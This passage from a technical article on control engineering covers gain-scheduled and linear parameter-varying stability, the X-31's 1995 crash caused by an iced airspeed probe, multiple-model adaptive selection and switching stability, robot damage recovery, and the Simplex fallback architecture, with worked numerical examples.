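Stored trim commands can cause the same problem. A missile autopilot may look up the fin angle that balances the missile at the measured angle of attack, then add its corrections. Shamma and Cloutier point out that this lookup creates another feedback loop, through which rapid changes in angle of attack could make the missile's structure vibrate. Their controller commands the fin's rate of movement instead of its position, and an integrator converts that rate into a position, so the controller needs no stored fin angle. *Gain Scheduling Control of Gas Turbine Engines* (2012) uses the same solution for engines. Designers can also linearize the complete scheduled controller, including its table, and compare it with the one they intended, as Naäman does for an F-16 model.

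### One Lyapunov function for the whole table

*Linear parameter-varying* design accounts for changing conditions directly by treating the plant as a family of linear systems, $x' = A(\rho)x$, where $x$ lists quantities such as speeds and angles, and the scheduling variable $\rho$ may move anywhere within a stated range. Engineers look for one Lyapunov function that falls for every value of $\rho$. If they find one, the system is stable however $\rho$ moves within that range, because the same measure of distance keeps falling as conditions change.

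The roll controller in the table passes this test easily. With no roll command, $V = p^2$ falls at every altitude, so changing altitude cannot destabilize that simplified loop at any speed of change. Systems that store energy in more than one form are harder. Consider a weight on a spring with stiffness $\rho$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and damping $c$:

$$x'' = -c\,x' - \rho\,x$$

At any constant stiffness, the weight settles as long as $c$ is positive. To cover changing stiffness, try

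$$V = (x')^2 + c\,x\,x' + \left(\tfrac{c^2}{2}+m\right)x^2$$

where $m$ is a number that the engineer may choose. Its rate of change is

$$V' = -c\,(x')^2 - 2(\rho-m)\,x\,x' - c\rho\,x^2$$

This is negative for every motion if $|\rho - m| < c\sqrt{\rho}$. A single value of $m$ satisfies the condition at both $\rho = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1.5$ only if $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{1.5}-\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.52. With damping of 0.6 and $m = 0.87$, for example, the stiffness can jump within this range arbitrarily fast.

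The proof requires more damping than the weight needs to be stable. The most harmful variation stiffens the spring whenever the weight moves toward the center and softens it whenever the weight moves away. Following the motion through one swing shows that even this variation makes the oscillation grow only when $c$ is below about 0.33. When $c$ is between 0.33 and 0.52, the system is stable under every possible variation, but no single function of this quadratic form can prove it. Engineers call such a test *conservative*, meaning that it never passes an unstable design but fails some stable ones.

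For larger systems, engineers write $V = x^{T}Px$, where $P$ is a table of coefficients, and ask a computer to find a $P$ that satisfies the matrix inequality

$$A(\rho)^{T}P + P\,A(\rho) < 0$$

for every $\rho$ in the range. Here "< 0" means that $V$ falls for every nonzero $x$. One way to reduce the conservatism is to let $P$ vary with $\rho$ and put a limit $\nu$ on how fast $\rho$ may change:

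$$A(\rho)^{T}P(\rho) + P(\rho)\,A(\rho) + \rho'\,\frac{dP}{d\rho} < 0 \quad\text{whenever } |\rho'| \le \nu$$

The new term accounts for the change in $V$ that the movement of $\rho$ causes. This replaces the advice to "vary slowly" with a number that engineers can compare with what the aircraft can do.

Seiler and colleagues applied both versions to their scheduled controller for the X-53. They measured how strongly the loop could amplify a disturbance entering at the flap, first for a rigid aircraft and then with its three slowest structural vibrations included. Their rate limits were Mach 0.02 per second and 1,000 feet of altitude per second.

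| Altitude and Mach number | Rigid aircraft | With three vibrations |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (worst of 12 points) | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Changing at any rate, constant $P$ | at most 3.79 | no bound found |
| Changing within the rate limits, varying $P$ | at most 1.59 | at most 1.55 |

The missing bound does not mean the aircraft is unstable. The researchers had a computer search for the speed changes that most worsened the flap's response to a sudden disturbance. The response grew by about 14 percent when Mach number could change at unrealistic rates, and by about 8 percent when they limited the rate to roughly 0.02 per second. The search can miss a worse case, so it does not replace the bound, but it suggests that much of the 3.79 comes from the method.

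Seiler and colleagues also used the analysis to find a weakness that frozen tests could not detect. They compared two ways of programming the same controller, identical at every constant flight condition. One applied the stored, altitude-dependent numbers after a filter. The other applied some of them before it, which delayed the effect of a change in those numbers on the flap. Under the same rate limits, the bound for the rigid aircraft rose from 1.59 with the first version to 3.43 with the second.

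These guarantees take a lot of computation. By Seiler and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of variables in a large model multiplies the work by roughly 128. Their full X-53 model had 65 variables, which was too many, so they analyzed a version with seven. Their software also checks the inequality only at the 12 grid points, so the guarantees are unproved for the conditions in between. The new controller they designed by the linear parameter-varying method performed much like the conventional one, with a bound of 1.43 against 1.59. Its main advantage was that the designer no longer had to worry about how to program it. The study was a simulation, and the X-53's flights in 2004 and 2005 used controllers that engineers had designed and tested at separate points.

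### The X-31 and a false airspeed

All of this analysis assumes a correct measurement of the scheduling variable. The X-31, a US-German research aircraft for extreme maneuvers at high angles of attack, crashed on 19 January 1995 because that measurement was wrong.

*Breaking the mishap chain* (Merlin, Bendrick and Holland, 2012) draws on the official investigation to describe the aircraft's flight control system. In its basic mode, the system scheduled its gains on Mach number, altitude and angle of attack. It also had three *reversionary modes* for sensor failures. One, R3, was for failures of the air data, the pressure measurements computers use to calculate airspeed and altitude. R3 used a fixed set of gains that kept the aircraft stable over a wide range of conditions, including landing. Air data computers had failed several times early in the program, and the pilots had landed safely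 in R3.

A probe on the nose supplied the pressures. In 1993 engineers had replaced the original, heated probe with a *Kiel probe*, which has a shroud around its tip and measured more accurately at high angles of attack. The new probe had no heater, and its internal shape let ice form in conditions that would not have affected the old one. A NASA spokesman said researchers had thought heating unnecessary in the desert (*Build-Up of Ice Blamed in Test Flight Crash of X-31 Jet*, Los Angeles Times, 1995). The notice explaining the change was lost before publication, and nobody labeled the heater switch in the cockpit as inoperative. Four of the five active X-31 pilots believed the heater still worked.

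The accident flight was the last one planned for that aircraft. Karl-Heinz Lang, a German test pilot, was flying between 20,000 and 24,000 feet near a layer of cloud when he noticed moisture in the air. He switched on the heater and asked the test conductor on the ground to remind him to turn it off. An engineer in the control room said that the Kiel probe had no heat, but Lang could not hear the conversation. His display later showed 207 knots at an angle of attack of 20 degrees, an impossible combination at that power setting. Lang suspected ice but assumed the heater was working.

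During the landing checklist, the test conductor told Lang that the heater "may not be hooked up." Lang answered sarcastically, and four seconds later a warning tone sounded. The nose swung up and down, farther each time, until it pointed past the vertical, and the aircraft rolled sharply. Lang ejected and survived with serious back injuries.

According to NASA's *X-31 Enhanced Fighter Maneuverability Demonstrator*, ice had narrowed the inside of the probe, and the computers calculated an airspeed well below the true one. The schedule therefore supplied low-speed gains, which were too strong for the X-31's actual speed. In a table that compensates exactly for dynamic pressure, an airspeed reading 30 percent too low doubles the gain.

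Lang could have saved the aircraft by pressing the R3 button at any time before it went out of control. The control system could sound a tone and light the button, but it could not select R3 by itself. It detected an air data failure only when its two air data computers disagreed. Both computers received their pressure from the same probe, so the ice gave them the same false reading. John Bosworth, the X-31's chief engineer at NASA's Dryden center, told Levine in *X-31's loss* that the air data was redundant electronically but not mechanically.

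Engineers had come close to finding this fault years earlier. A 1989 safety analysis listed a blocked probe as a hazard but assumed that the system would switch to a reversionary mode. In simulations before the first flight, false pressures led to loss of control. The engineers decided that only something like a bird strike during takeoff or landing could cause such a failure and that the pilot would have time to select R3, and they filed no problem report. In slides published with the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2024), David Webber, a former X-31 test conductor who was in the control room that day, adds that there was no published procedure for selecting R3 without an alert. Pilots trained to select the reversionary modes only when a test called for it.

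Merlin and colleagues emphasize human factors: too much trust in automation, poor records of changes to the aircraft, and control room staff who did not pass on what they knew. Those failures explain why nobody caught the fault, but the control system was also vulnerable by design, because one blocked tube could corrupt both the schedule and the check on it. The gains had worked through hundreds of flights, and the X-31 had a suitable mode, R3, for the condition it met. Selection failed, first because the table received a false airspeed, and then because the choice between the table and R3 depended on a pilot who had not received the right warning.

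A separate probe might have helped, unlike another air data computer on the same probe, but two unheated probes could ice up together. The control room and the pilot already had independent evidence of a problem, since the airspeed reading did not fit the angle of attack and engine power. Software could make that comparison continuously and select R3 when the mismatch persisted. Its designers would have to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate, because a false alarm would make the aircraft revert unnecessarily, which for the X-31 meant giving up the thrust vectoring that let it fly beyond a normal aircraft's stall.

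## Choosing among modes and switching between them

The X-31 crashed because its gain schedule relied on a false airspeed reading. A selector doesn't need airspeed if it can infer the right mode from how the plant responds. The supervisor in the first section does this by using the controller whose model has best predicted the plant's output.

### Inferring the mode from prediction errors

NASA used the F-8C, a Navy fighter, to test digital flight controls in the 1970s. In *The stochastic control of the F-8C aircraft*, Athans, Castanon and colleagues (1977) applied *multiple-model adaptive control* to it. The design rules did not allow sensors for airspeed, altitude or angle of attack, so they could not use an ordinary gain schedule. They had models of the aircraft in 16 flight conditions, and for each condition they designed a controller containing a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the next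 measurement from earlier measurements and commands. They could calculate in advance how large each filter's prediction errors should normally be.

The selector compared the predictions with new measurements eight times a second and updated the probability of each model by Bayes' rule. For a single sensor, let $r_i$ be the latest error of model $i$ and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the errors it should make. The update is

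$$P_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\beta_i\, e^{-r_i^2/2\sigma_i^2}\, P_i}{\sum_j \beta_j\, e^{-r_j^2/2\sigma_j^2}\, P_j}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Suppose two models start with equal probabilities, both have $\sigma = 1$, and their errors are 0.5 and 2. The exponential factors are $e^{-0.125}$, or 0.88, and $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, so the first model's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.87. A second pair of errors of the same size raises it to 0.98.

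The F-8C design added up the commands of all the controllers, weighting each by its model's probability. Fekri, Athans and Pascoal (2006), in *Issues, Progress and New Results in Robust Adaptive Control*, call this "probabilistic gain-scheduling" because the probabilities replace the missing airspeed reading. They add that a version that uses only the most probable controller is much more sensitive to noise.

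The selector's speed depends on how far apart the models' predictions are. If two predictions differ by $d$ standard deviations and one model is exact, the log odds in its favor grow by an average of $d^2/2$ per measurement. With $d = 1$, that model's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.999 in about 14 measurements, which takes less than two seconds at the F-8C's rate. With $d = 0.1$, it takes about 1,400 measurements, or nearly three minutes.

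Small disagreements between the models are normal in steady flight because, as Fu (2014) explains in *Switching Adaptive Control*, good control suppresses the responses that would tell the models apart. Much of the theory describes only long-run behavior. *A least-square method for non-asymptotic identification in linear switching control* (2024) studies how to guarantee that the selector identifies the right model from limited data.

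When all the errors are close to zero, the exponential factors are close to 1, so the constants $\beta_i$ determine how the model probabilities change. A model whose predicted errors are half as large as another's has twice the $\beta$. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.80 and then 0.89 over three measurements, whichever model is right.

This drift appeared in early simulations of the F-8C in supersonic flight at 40,000 feet. Within a second of a simulated sideways gust, the selector gave a high probability to the correct model out of five. A few seconds later, when the aircraft had settled, the probability moved to another model. The aircraft still recovered well, and its response was almost identical when the engineers replaced the correct model with a different one. They concluded that overall performance was a better test of the method than the probabilities. Their conclusion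 is reasonable where neighboring controllers all suit the aircraft, but the results also mean that a high probability is weak evidence that the selector has chosen correctly.

### Accumulated errors and hysteresis

Unlike the F-8C design, the supervisor that Morse, Hespanha and Liberzon developed uses only one controller at a time. Some earlier designs connected candidate controllers to the plant one after another and discarded those that failed. Morse's supervisor can usually find a suitable controller without trying the others on the plant. Fu calls Morse's 1996 and 1997 papers a major breakthrough.

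The supervisor keeps a running cost for each model, called a *monitoring signal*, by adding up its squared prediction errors $e_i$ and gradually discounting the older ones:

$$\mu_i(t) = \int_0^t e^{-\alpha(t-s)}\, e_i(s)^2\, ds$$

The rate $\alpha$ sets how fast an error's weight decays with age. At $\alpha = 0.02$ per second, the weight halves in about 35 seconds.

Hespanha and colleagues simulated such a supervisor on a flexible robot arm. The supervisor had to bring the arm's tip to a target while the load's mass and the position of a bending sensor were unknown and kept changing. Conventional adaptive control would need a manageable set of equations that explicitly included both quantities, and the physics of a bending beam does not yield one. The researchers instead laid a grid over the possible values and designed 18 controllers by standard methods. A practical advantage of selection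 is that each controller can be an ordinary fixed design.

If the supervisor always used the model with the lowest cost, noise could make it switch back and forth rapidly between two similar models. Engineers call this *chattering*. *Hysteresis* prevents it by requiring a rival to win by a margin. In the rule that Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, analyze, the supervisor leaves the active mode $a$ only when

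$$(1+h)\,\min_i \mu_i \le \mu_a$$

With a margin of $h = 0.1$ and a current cost of 1.0, the system switches only if another mode's cost is below about 0.91. A cost of 0.85 triggers a switch because 1.1 × 0.85 is 0.935, which is less than 1.0, but a cost of 0.95 does not because 1.1 × 0.95 is 1.045.

Hespanha and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of switches. For $N$ models whose costs are positive and never fall, let $R$ be the lowest final cost divided by the lowest starting cost. The number of switches is then at most

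$$1 + N + \frac{N \ln R}{\ln(1+h)}$$

With four models and a cost that doubles, a margin of 0.1 allows at most 34 switches, and a margin of 0.5 allows at most 11. If the best model's cost stops growing, switching must eventually stop. However, a wider margin may let the supervisor stay indefinitely with a worse model. With a margin of 0.5, that model's cost can be up to 50 percent above the best.

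Narendra and Balakrishnan (1997), in *Adaptive control using multiple models*, combine selection with learning. They describe an intelligent controller as one that recognizes which environment it is in and responds suitably. After a sudden change, their controller quickly chooses among fixed models, then refines the match using a model with adjustable parameters. This improves the plant's response during the change, but the refined parameters are no longer among those that engineers tested.

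### How stable modes can combine into an unstable system

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two errors that a controller should bring to zero, such as an error in angle and an error in turning rate. Consider two modes in which they evolve as $x' = A_1x$ and $x' = A_2x$, where

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 4 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each mode is stable on its own, but switching between them can make an error grow. In mode 1, $x_2$ decays steadily but feeds $x_1$, which can grow considerably before it decays too. If $x_1$ starts at 0 and $x_2$ at 1, $x_1$ follows $4te^{-t}$ and peaks at 1.47 after one unit of time. If the selector switches to mode 2 at that moment, the large $x_1$ feeds $x_2$, which reaches 2.30 one unit later, more than double the original error of 1.

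To find out when this continues, multiply the effects of the two modes. If each stays active for a time $t$, one full cycle multiplies the errors by

$$M = e^{A_2t}e^{A_1t} = e^{-2t}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4t \\ 4t & 1+16t^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The larger eigenvalue of $M$, which is the growth factor in the worst direction, is $e^{2(\theta - t)}$, where $\sinh\theta = 2t$. The errors grow from cycle to cycle if $\theta > t$, or equivalently $\sinh t < 2t$, which holds when each mode lasts less than about 2.18 units. They shrink if each mode lasts longer. Holding each mode for 1 unit multiplies the error by about 2.4 per cycle, while holding each for 3 units multiplies it by about 0.36.

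Very fast alternation makes the plant behave like the average of the two modes:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1+A_2) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −3. The positive eigenvalue makes errors in one direction grow as $e^t$. Such a pair of modes cannot have a common Lyapunov function, because that function would rule out divergence under any switching.

Blending can cause the same instability without any switching. If these modes came from two sets of feedback gains on one plant, a selector that weighted each by 0.5 would produce the unstable average. The F-8C design blends commands in this way, weighting them by probability. In *Multiple Model Adaptive Control With Mixing*, Kuipers and Ioannou design the mixing as well, so that the combined controller meets the requirements.

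### Dwell time

One remedy is to make the selector keep each mode active for a minimum time, called the *dwell time*, before switching again. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains this in terms of energy, which a switch may add and a stable mode removes if it stays active long enough.

To derive the condition, suppose that in every mode the size of the error obeys

$$|x(t)| \le c\,e^{-\lambda t}\,|x(0)|$$

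Here $\lambda$ is a rate of decay and $c \ge 1$ allows for temporary growth. If each mode stays active for at least $\tau$, the error at one switch is at most $ce^{-\lambda\tau}$ times the error at the previous one. This factor is below 1, and the errors converge, if

$$\tau > \frac{\ln c}{\lambda}$$

In the two-matrix example, $\lambda = 0.5$ works with a growth allowance of $c \approx 2.99$ and gives a dwell time of 2.19, very close to the exact limit. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the growth allowance rises to $c \approx 14.7$ and the dwell time to 2.99. Both dwell times are safe, but the second makes the selector wait longer than necessary. The condition covers switches in any order and at any times, provided they are at least the dwell time apart, while the earlier calculation covered only regular alternation.

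Waiting to switch is dangerous if the active mode is the wrong one. Hespanha and colleagues warn that performance can become unacceptable before the next permitted switch, and that the state of some nonlinear plants can grow to infinity in finite time. For example, the solution of $x' = x^2$ starting at 1 is $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t = 1$, so a dwell time of 2 would end too late.

A less rigid rule limits the average rate of switching. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that switching among stable linear systems is safe if it is slow on average. Their condition limits the number of switches in any period of length $T$ to $N_0 + T/\tau_a$, where $N_0$ permits a short burst and $\tau_a$ is the average dwell time. Each switch can multiply the error by up to $c$, so the error after time $T$ is at most

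$$c^{\,N_0+1}\,e^{-(\lambda - \ln c/\tau_a)\,T}$$

times the original. It converges if $\tau_a$ exceeds $\ln c/\lambda$, the same threshold as before. The burst still matters in the short term. With $c = 3$ and $N_0 = 3$, the formula permits an 81-fold growth of the error before it decays, which could carry an aircraft far outside its flight envelope.

The thresholds for fixed and average dwell time can differ when engineers calculate them more tightly for particular modes. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a limit that is safe as a fixed dwell time is not safe as an average.

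Hysteresis can enforce an average dwell time without a timer. When old errors lose weight at the rate $\alpha$ and the best model's cost stays bounded, the limit on the number of switches implies a long-run average of at least

$$\tau_a = \frac{\ln(1+h)}{\alpha N}$$

With a margin of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.02$ per second, this is 1.2 seconds for four models and 0.24 seconds for 20.

A smaller $\alpha$ would lengthen the guaranteed average time between switches, but it slows the reaction to a real change. Suppose the active model's mean squared error has been 1 and a rival's 2, and a sudden change in the plant swaps the two errors. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the supervisor takes about 42 seconds to switch. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it takes about 4 seconds, but the guaranteed average drops to 0.12 seconds. The guarantee is a worst case, and a real supervisor would usually switch far less often. Still,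 designers who rely on the proof have to accept a slow selector, a wide margin or a short list of modes.

### Handing over without a jump

A switch can also disturb the plant because controllers have memory. Many controllers add up past errors, which lets them hold a steady command against a steady load. A simple one applies

$$u = ke + z, \qquad z' = k_I\,e$$

where $e$ is the error and $z$ is the accumulated part of the command. Suppose the active controller is holding the elevator at 5 degrees to balance an aircraft, almost entirely through $z$. A new controller that starts with $z = 0$ would drop nearly all of that deflection at once.

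Running the standby controller in the background does not solve the problem. If the active controller leaves a steady error of 0.1 degrees and the standby has $k_I = 1$ per second, the standby's $z$ grows by 6 degrees in a minute. The standby's command has no effect on the aircraft, so it cannot reduce the error, and $z$ keeps growing.

*Bumpless transfer* avoids the jump by setting the new controller's memory at the moment of the switch. For the controller above, this means setting $z = u_{\text{old}} - ke$. If the old command is 5 degrees, the error is 0.2 and $k$ is 2, then $z$ starts at 4.6 and the elevator does not move.

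A smooth command does not guarantee stability. Paxman and Vinnicombe, in *Stability of Reset Switching Systems*, warn against two common shortcuts. Resetting the controller's memory to zero, or passing it unchanged to the next controller, can perform badly or even cause instability. They give each mode its own Lyapunov function and require that the new mode's value after a switch be no higher than the old mode's value before it. Since the plant's state cannot jump, the designer can meet this condition only by choosing the new controller's memory. They start the new controller with the memory that minimizes its Lyapunov function for the plant's current state.

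Their example is a lightly damped plant that behaves like a weight on a spring. Gains of 2 and 4 each stabilize it on their own. But applying the higher gain on the way to the center and the lower one on the way out makes the swings grow, as with the varying spring in the previous section. Here they grow by about 10 percent every half cycle.

These controllers are plain gains with no internal variables to reset. Paxman and Vinnicombe rebuilt them in an equivalent form that has internal variables. The same pattern of switching then became stable, although the plant took more than 50 seconds to settle. Resetting the internal variables at each switch made it settle much faster. They also cite a result by Hespanha and Morse that, for a given linear plant, designers can always implement a family of stabilizing controllers so that any switching among them is stable. The certificate for a mode therefore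 has to specify how its controller stores its internal variables and passes them on at a switch, because two versions that behave identically in separate tests can behave differently after a switch. Hespanha and Morse's result assumes that the plant stays the same while the controllers change, which is not the case when an aircraft accelerates or suffers damage.

### How many modes are enough

None of these methods helps if every mode on the list is wrong for the plant. Fu explains why a finite list can cover a continuous range of plants. A controller that works for one plant also works for others sufficiently close to it, and a finite number of such neighborhoods can cover any closed and bounded range. That number can be large, though. One early method needed 192,000 candidate controllers for a plant of moderate complexity with five inputs and five outputs. Han and Narendra also acknowledge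 in *Second Level Adaptation Using Multiple Models* that multiple-model methods generally need many models.

Fekri and colleagues argue that the required performance should determine the number of modes. The designer first finds the best performance possible without adaptation, using a single controller for the entire range, and the best performance possible with perfect knowledge, using the best controller for each exact condition. If the gap between them is large enough to justify adaptation, the designer sets a target, such as 75 percent of the ideal performance. Starting from one end of the range, the designer widens the first mode's share until its performance falls to the target, then begins the next mode there.

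The same procedure works for the simple aircraft controller in the first section, where each correction removes a fraction $a$ of the error and $a$ is proportional to dynamic pressure. Suppose each correction may leave at most half of the error, in either direction. Then $a$ must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so one gain covers a threefold range of dynamic pressure. Three gains cover the 25-fold range that results from a fivefold range of speed. The last column shows the result for six independent conditions that each vary 25-fold and need the same number of divisions.

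| Largest share of error left | Range one gain covers | Gains for one condition | Combinations for six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3-fold | 3 | 729 |
| 20% | 1.5-fold | 8 | 262,144 |
| 5% | 1.1-fold | 33 | about 1.3 billion |

Failures multiply the number of modes just as extra scheduling variables do. A machine with 18 motors, each either working or dead, has $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible combinations, not counting motors that are weak or stuck.

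A selector normally still chooses something when no candidate fits, because it only compares the candidates with one another. If the two models with unit noise from the earlier example have errors of 6 and 7, both errors are almost impossible for a correct model, since an error of at least 6 standard deviations should occur about twice in a billion measurements. Yet the update raises the first model's probability from 0.5 to 0.998. The probabilities must sum to one, so a model's probability can approach one just because the model is less wrong than the others.

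The size of the errors can show that every candidate fits poorly, even when the probabilities don't. Fekri and colleagues expect correct identification as long as the errors stay within about three or four standard deviations. They report that when conditions severely violate the design's assumptions, the probabilities can become "confused", which usually causes poor performance and in rare cases instability. They found this problem when the strength of outside disturbances varied widely, and designed a variant to handle it. A selector can also reject every candidate when all the errors are too large, but it then needs a fallback.

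Another approach, *unfalsified control*, uses no plant models. As Fekri and colleagues describe it, the selector connects one of several prepared controllers, monitors the result, and discards the controller if the plant starts to become unstable. The method assumes that at least one of the controllers will stabilize the plant, and that the plant can survive trials of those that won't.

### A repertoire of gaits for a damaged robot

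A walking robot can often survive such trials. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) prepared a six-legged robot for damage without listing the kinds of damage it might suffer. They built a large and varied repertoire of ways to walk, and let the robot search it after it was damaged.

Each gait had 36 adjustable numbers that controlled the robot's joints. The researchers classified gaits by only six numbers, the proportion of time that each leg touched the ground. With five levels per leg, this gives $5^6$ or 15,625 possible classes. Before deployment, a computer tested millions of gaits on a simulated undamaged robot and kept the fastest it found in each class. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

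When the robot's speed drops, it tries a promising gait from the map for a few seconds and measures the resulting speed. It then revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones. Suppose a gait predicted to reach 0.30 meters per second reaches only 0.10. The prediction for a very similar gait might fall from 0.28 to 0.12, while a quite different gait keeps its prediction of 0.25 and becomes the next candidate. If the first gait failed because it relies on a damaged leg, that one test can rule out hundreds of other gaits that rely on the same leg. The search ends when a tested gait exceeds 90 percent of the best speed still predicted anywhere in the map.

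The researchers ran 240 trials of this procedure on the physical robot, using eight separately generated maps. The table compares the median speeds, in meters per second, with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait from the repertoire |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
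| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four kinds of structural damage, the search typically took 66 seconds and eight physical tests. Cully and colleagues also tried a standard search over the 36 original numbers without the map, and it found no working gait, so the fast recovery depended on the repertoire. The same method let a robotic arm with eight joints compensate for 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, usually in less than 30 seconds.

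The repertoire eases the coverage problem because its entries describe different behaviors instead of different failures. A gait that hardly uses the middle left leg works whether that leg is broken, unpowered or missing, so nobody has to design a mode for each case. The approach still depends on how the behaviors are described and how varied they are. If a failure disabled every stored gait, the robot would have no working gait to select.

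The gaits stay fixed during operation, as bounded adaptation requires, but the robot learns which ones to use. Neither the simulation nor the robot's own trials certify a gait. The simulation tested each gait on an intact robot, and damage invalidates those results. The robot finds out whether a gait works by trying it, and most of the eight trials in a typical search are unsatisfactory.

Later work made those trials less burdensome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a 2018 successor by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, called reset-free trial and error. This method also starts from a precomputed repertoire. As the damaged robot moves, it learns how the damage changes the effect of each stored action, and it plans its next actions using those estimates and their uncertainty. The robot can continue its task while it learns,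 without anyone returning it to a starting point between trials. The 2019 paper's own method aims to diagnose the damage in a single attempt.

A walking robot that chooses a bad gait may stumble and lose a few seconds. But an aircraft that tries eight controllers for several seconds each may leave its flight envelope before it reaches the right one, unless a verified fallback can take over in time.

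## The Simplex architecture: an unverified controller with a verified fallback

A Simplex architecture prepares a verified fallback in advance. It has three parts. The *advanced controller* performs well but is unverified, and it may be a neural network. The *fallback* is a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe when it starts from any state in a known set, called the *recoverable region*. The *decision module*, which is the selector, passes on the advanced controller's commands only while the fallback could still take over safely.

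Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running.

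Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, and they give it a time limit. They can then check the order of the result in a single pass. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

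There is no equally quick test of whether an elevator command is correct, but a decision module can predict the state the command would lead to and check whether the fallback could keep the aircraft stable from there. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller is new and complex, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle.

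### The rule that keeps the plant recoverable

The recoverable region $R$ must meet two conditions, which Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, state formally. It contains no unsafe state, and a plant that starts in $R$ under the fallback never leaves it. Let $x$ be the current state, $u$ the advanced controller's proposed command and $\delta$ the time until the next decision. The decision module allows $u$ only if

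$$\text{Reach}_\delta(x,u) \subseteq R$$

where $\text{Reach}_\delta(x,u)$ is the set of all states in which the plant could be after $\delta$, whatever disturbances occur. The plant must also avoid unsafe states on the way there.

The safety proof starts with the plant in $R$. If the decision module allows the advanced controller's command, the check guarantees that the plant will be in $R$ at the next decision. If the module rejects the command, the fallback acts and keeps the plant in $R$. The same argument applies at every later decision, so a plant that starts in $R$ stays safe.

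This proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so the design is attractive for components that nobody can analyze fully. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the run-time layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. *GURU* (2026) applies it to learned agents, with validated solvers as the fallback.

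A car approaching an obstacle shows why the decision module has to look ahead. The car travels at 20 m/s, and its fallback brakes at $b = 5$ m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/2b$, or 40 m, so it is in the recoverable region whenever the gap is at least that long. But the advanced controller may accelerate at up to $a = 3$ m/s², and the decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds. Before the next check the car could travel 2.015 m and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 41.209 m to stop. The smallest gap at which it is safe to leave the advanced controller in charge is therefore

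$$v\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\delta^2 + \frac{(v+a\delta)^2}{2b} = 2.015 + 41.209 \approx 43.2 \text{ m}$$

If the decision module waited until the gap was 40 m, the car could hit the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s, even if it braked fully from the next check onward.

The 43.2 m threshold allows for the worst command. A decision module that checks the actual command can wait longer, until 42 m if the advanced controller proposes to hold its speed. Longer intervals between decisions require an earlier handover, at 74.4 m if the interval is one second.

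The calculation also depends on the braking model. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car that accelerates fully during the last period before the handover hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though every check passed. Engineers can plan for wet roads by assuming 4 m/s², but then the car has to hand over at 53.5 m even on dry roads. Simplex designers face this tradeoff repeatedly, because a cautious model makes the fallback take over when it isn't needed.

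The hardware and software must also work as the proof assumes. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the fallback or the switching software, the fallback runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers allowed for.

### Finding the recoverable region

For the car, one formula describes the whole region. The region is harder to describe for most plants, so engineers usually settle for a smaller one that they can prove is safe.

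A Lyapunov function provides one. Its value never rises under the fallback, so a plant that starts with $V(x) \le c$ can never exceed $c$. Engineers choose the largest $c$ for which this *level set* contains no unsafe state. Take a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path, and suppose its fallback steers so that the sideways error $x$ obeys $x'' = -2x' - x$. One Lyapunov function is

$$V = \tfrac{3}{2}x^2 + x\,x' + \tfrac{1}{2}(x')^2, \qquad V' = -x^2 - (x')^2$$

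The largest level set that stays within 1 m of the path is $V \le 1$. For a robot that is on its path but drifting sideways, this set includes drift speeds up to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ m/s. Solving the equation exactly shows that a robot with initial drift $v_0$ strays at most $v_0/e$ from the path, so the fallback can keep it within 1 m at drift speeds up to 2.72 m/s. A decision module that uses the level set would therefore intervene at about half the drift speed the fallback can handle.

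A *barrier certificate* allows regions of other shapes. It is a function that is negative at every unsafe state and that cannot fall from positive to negative under the fallback. For the car with gap $d$, engineers can use

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

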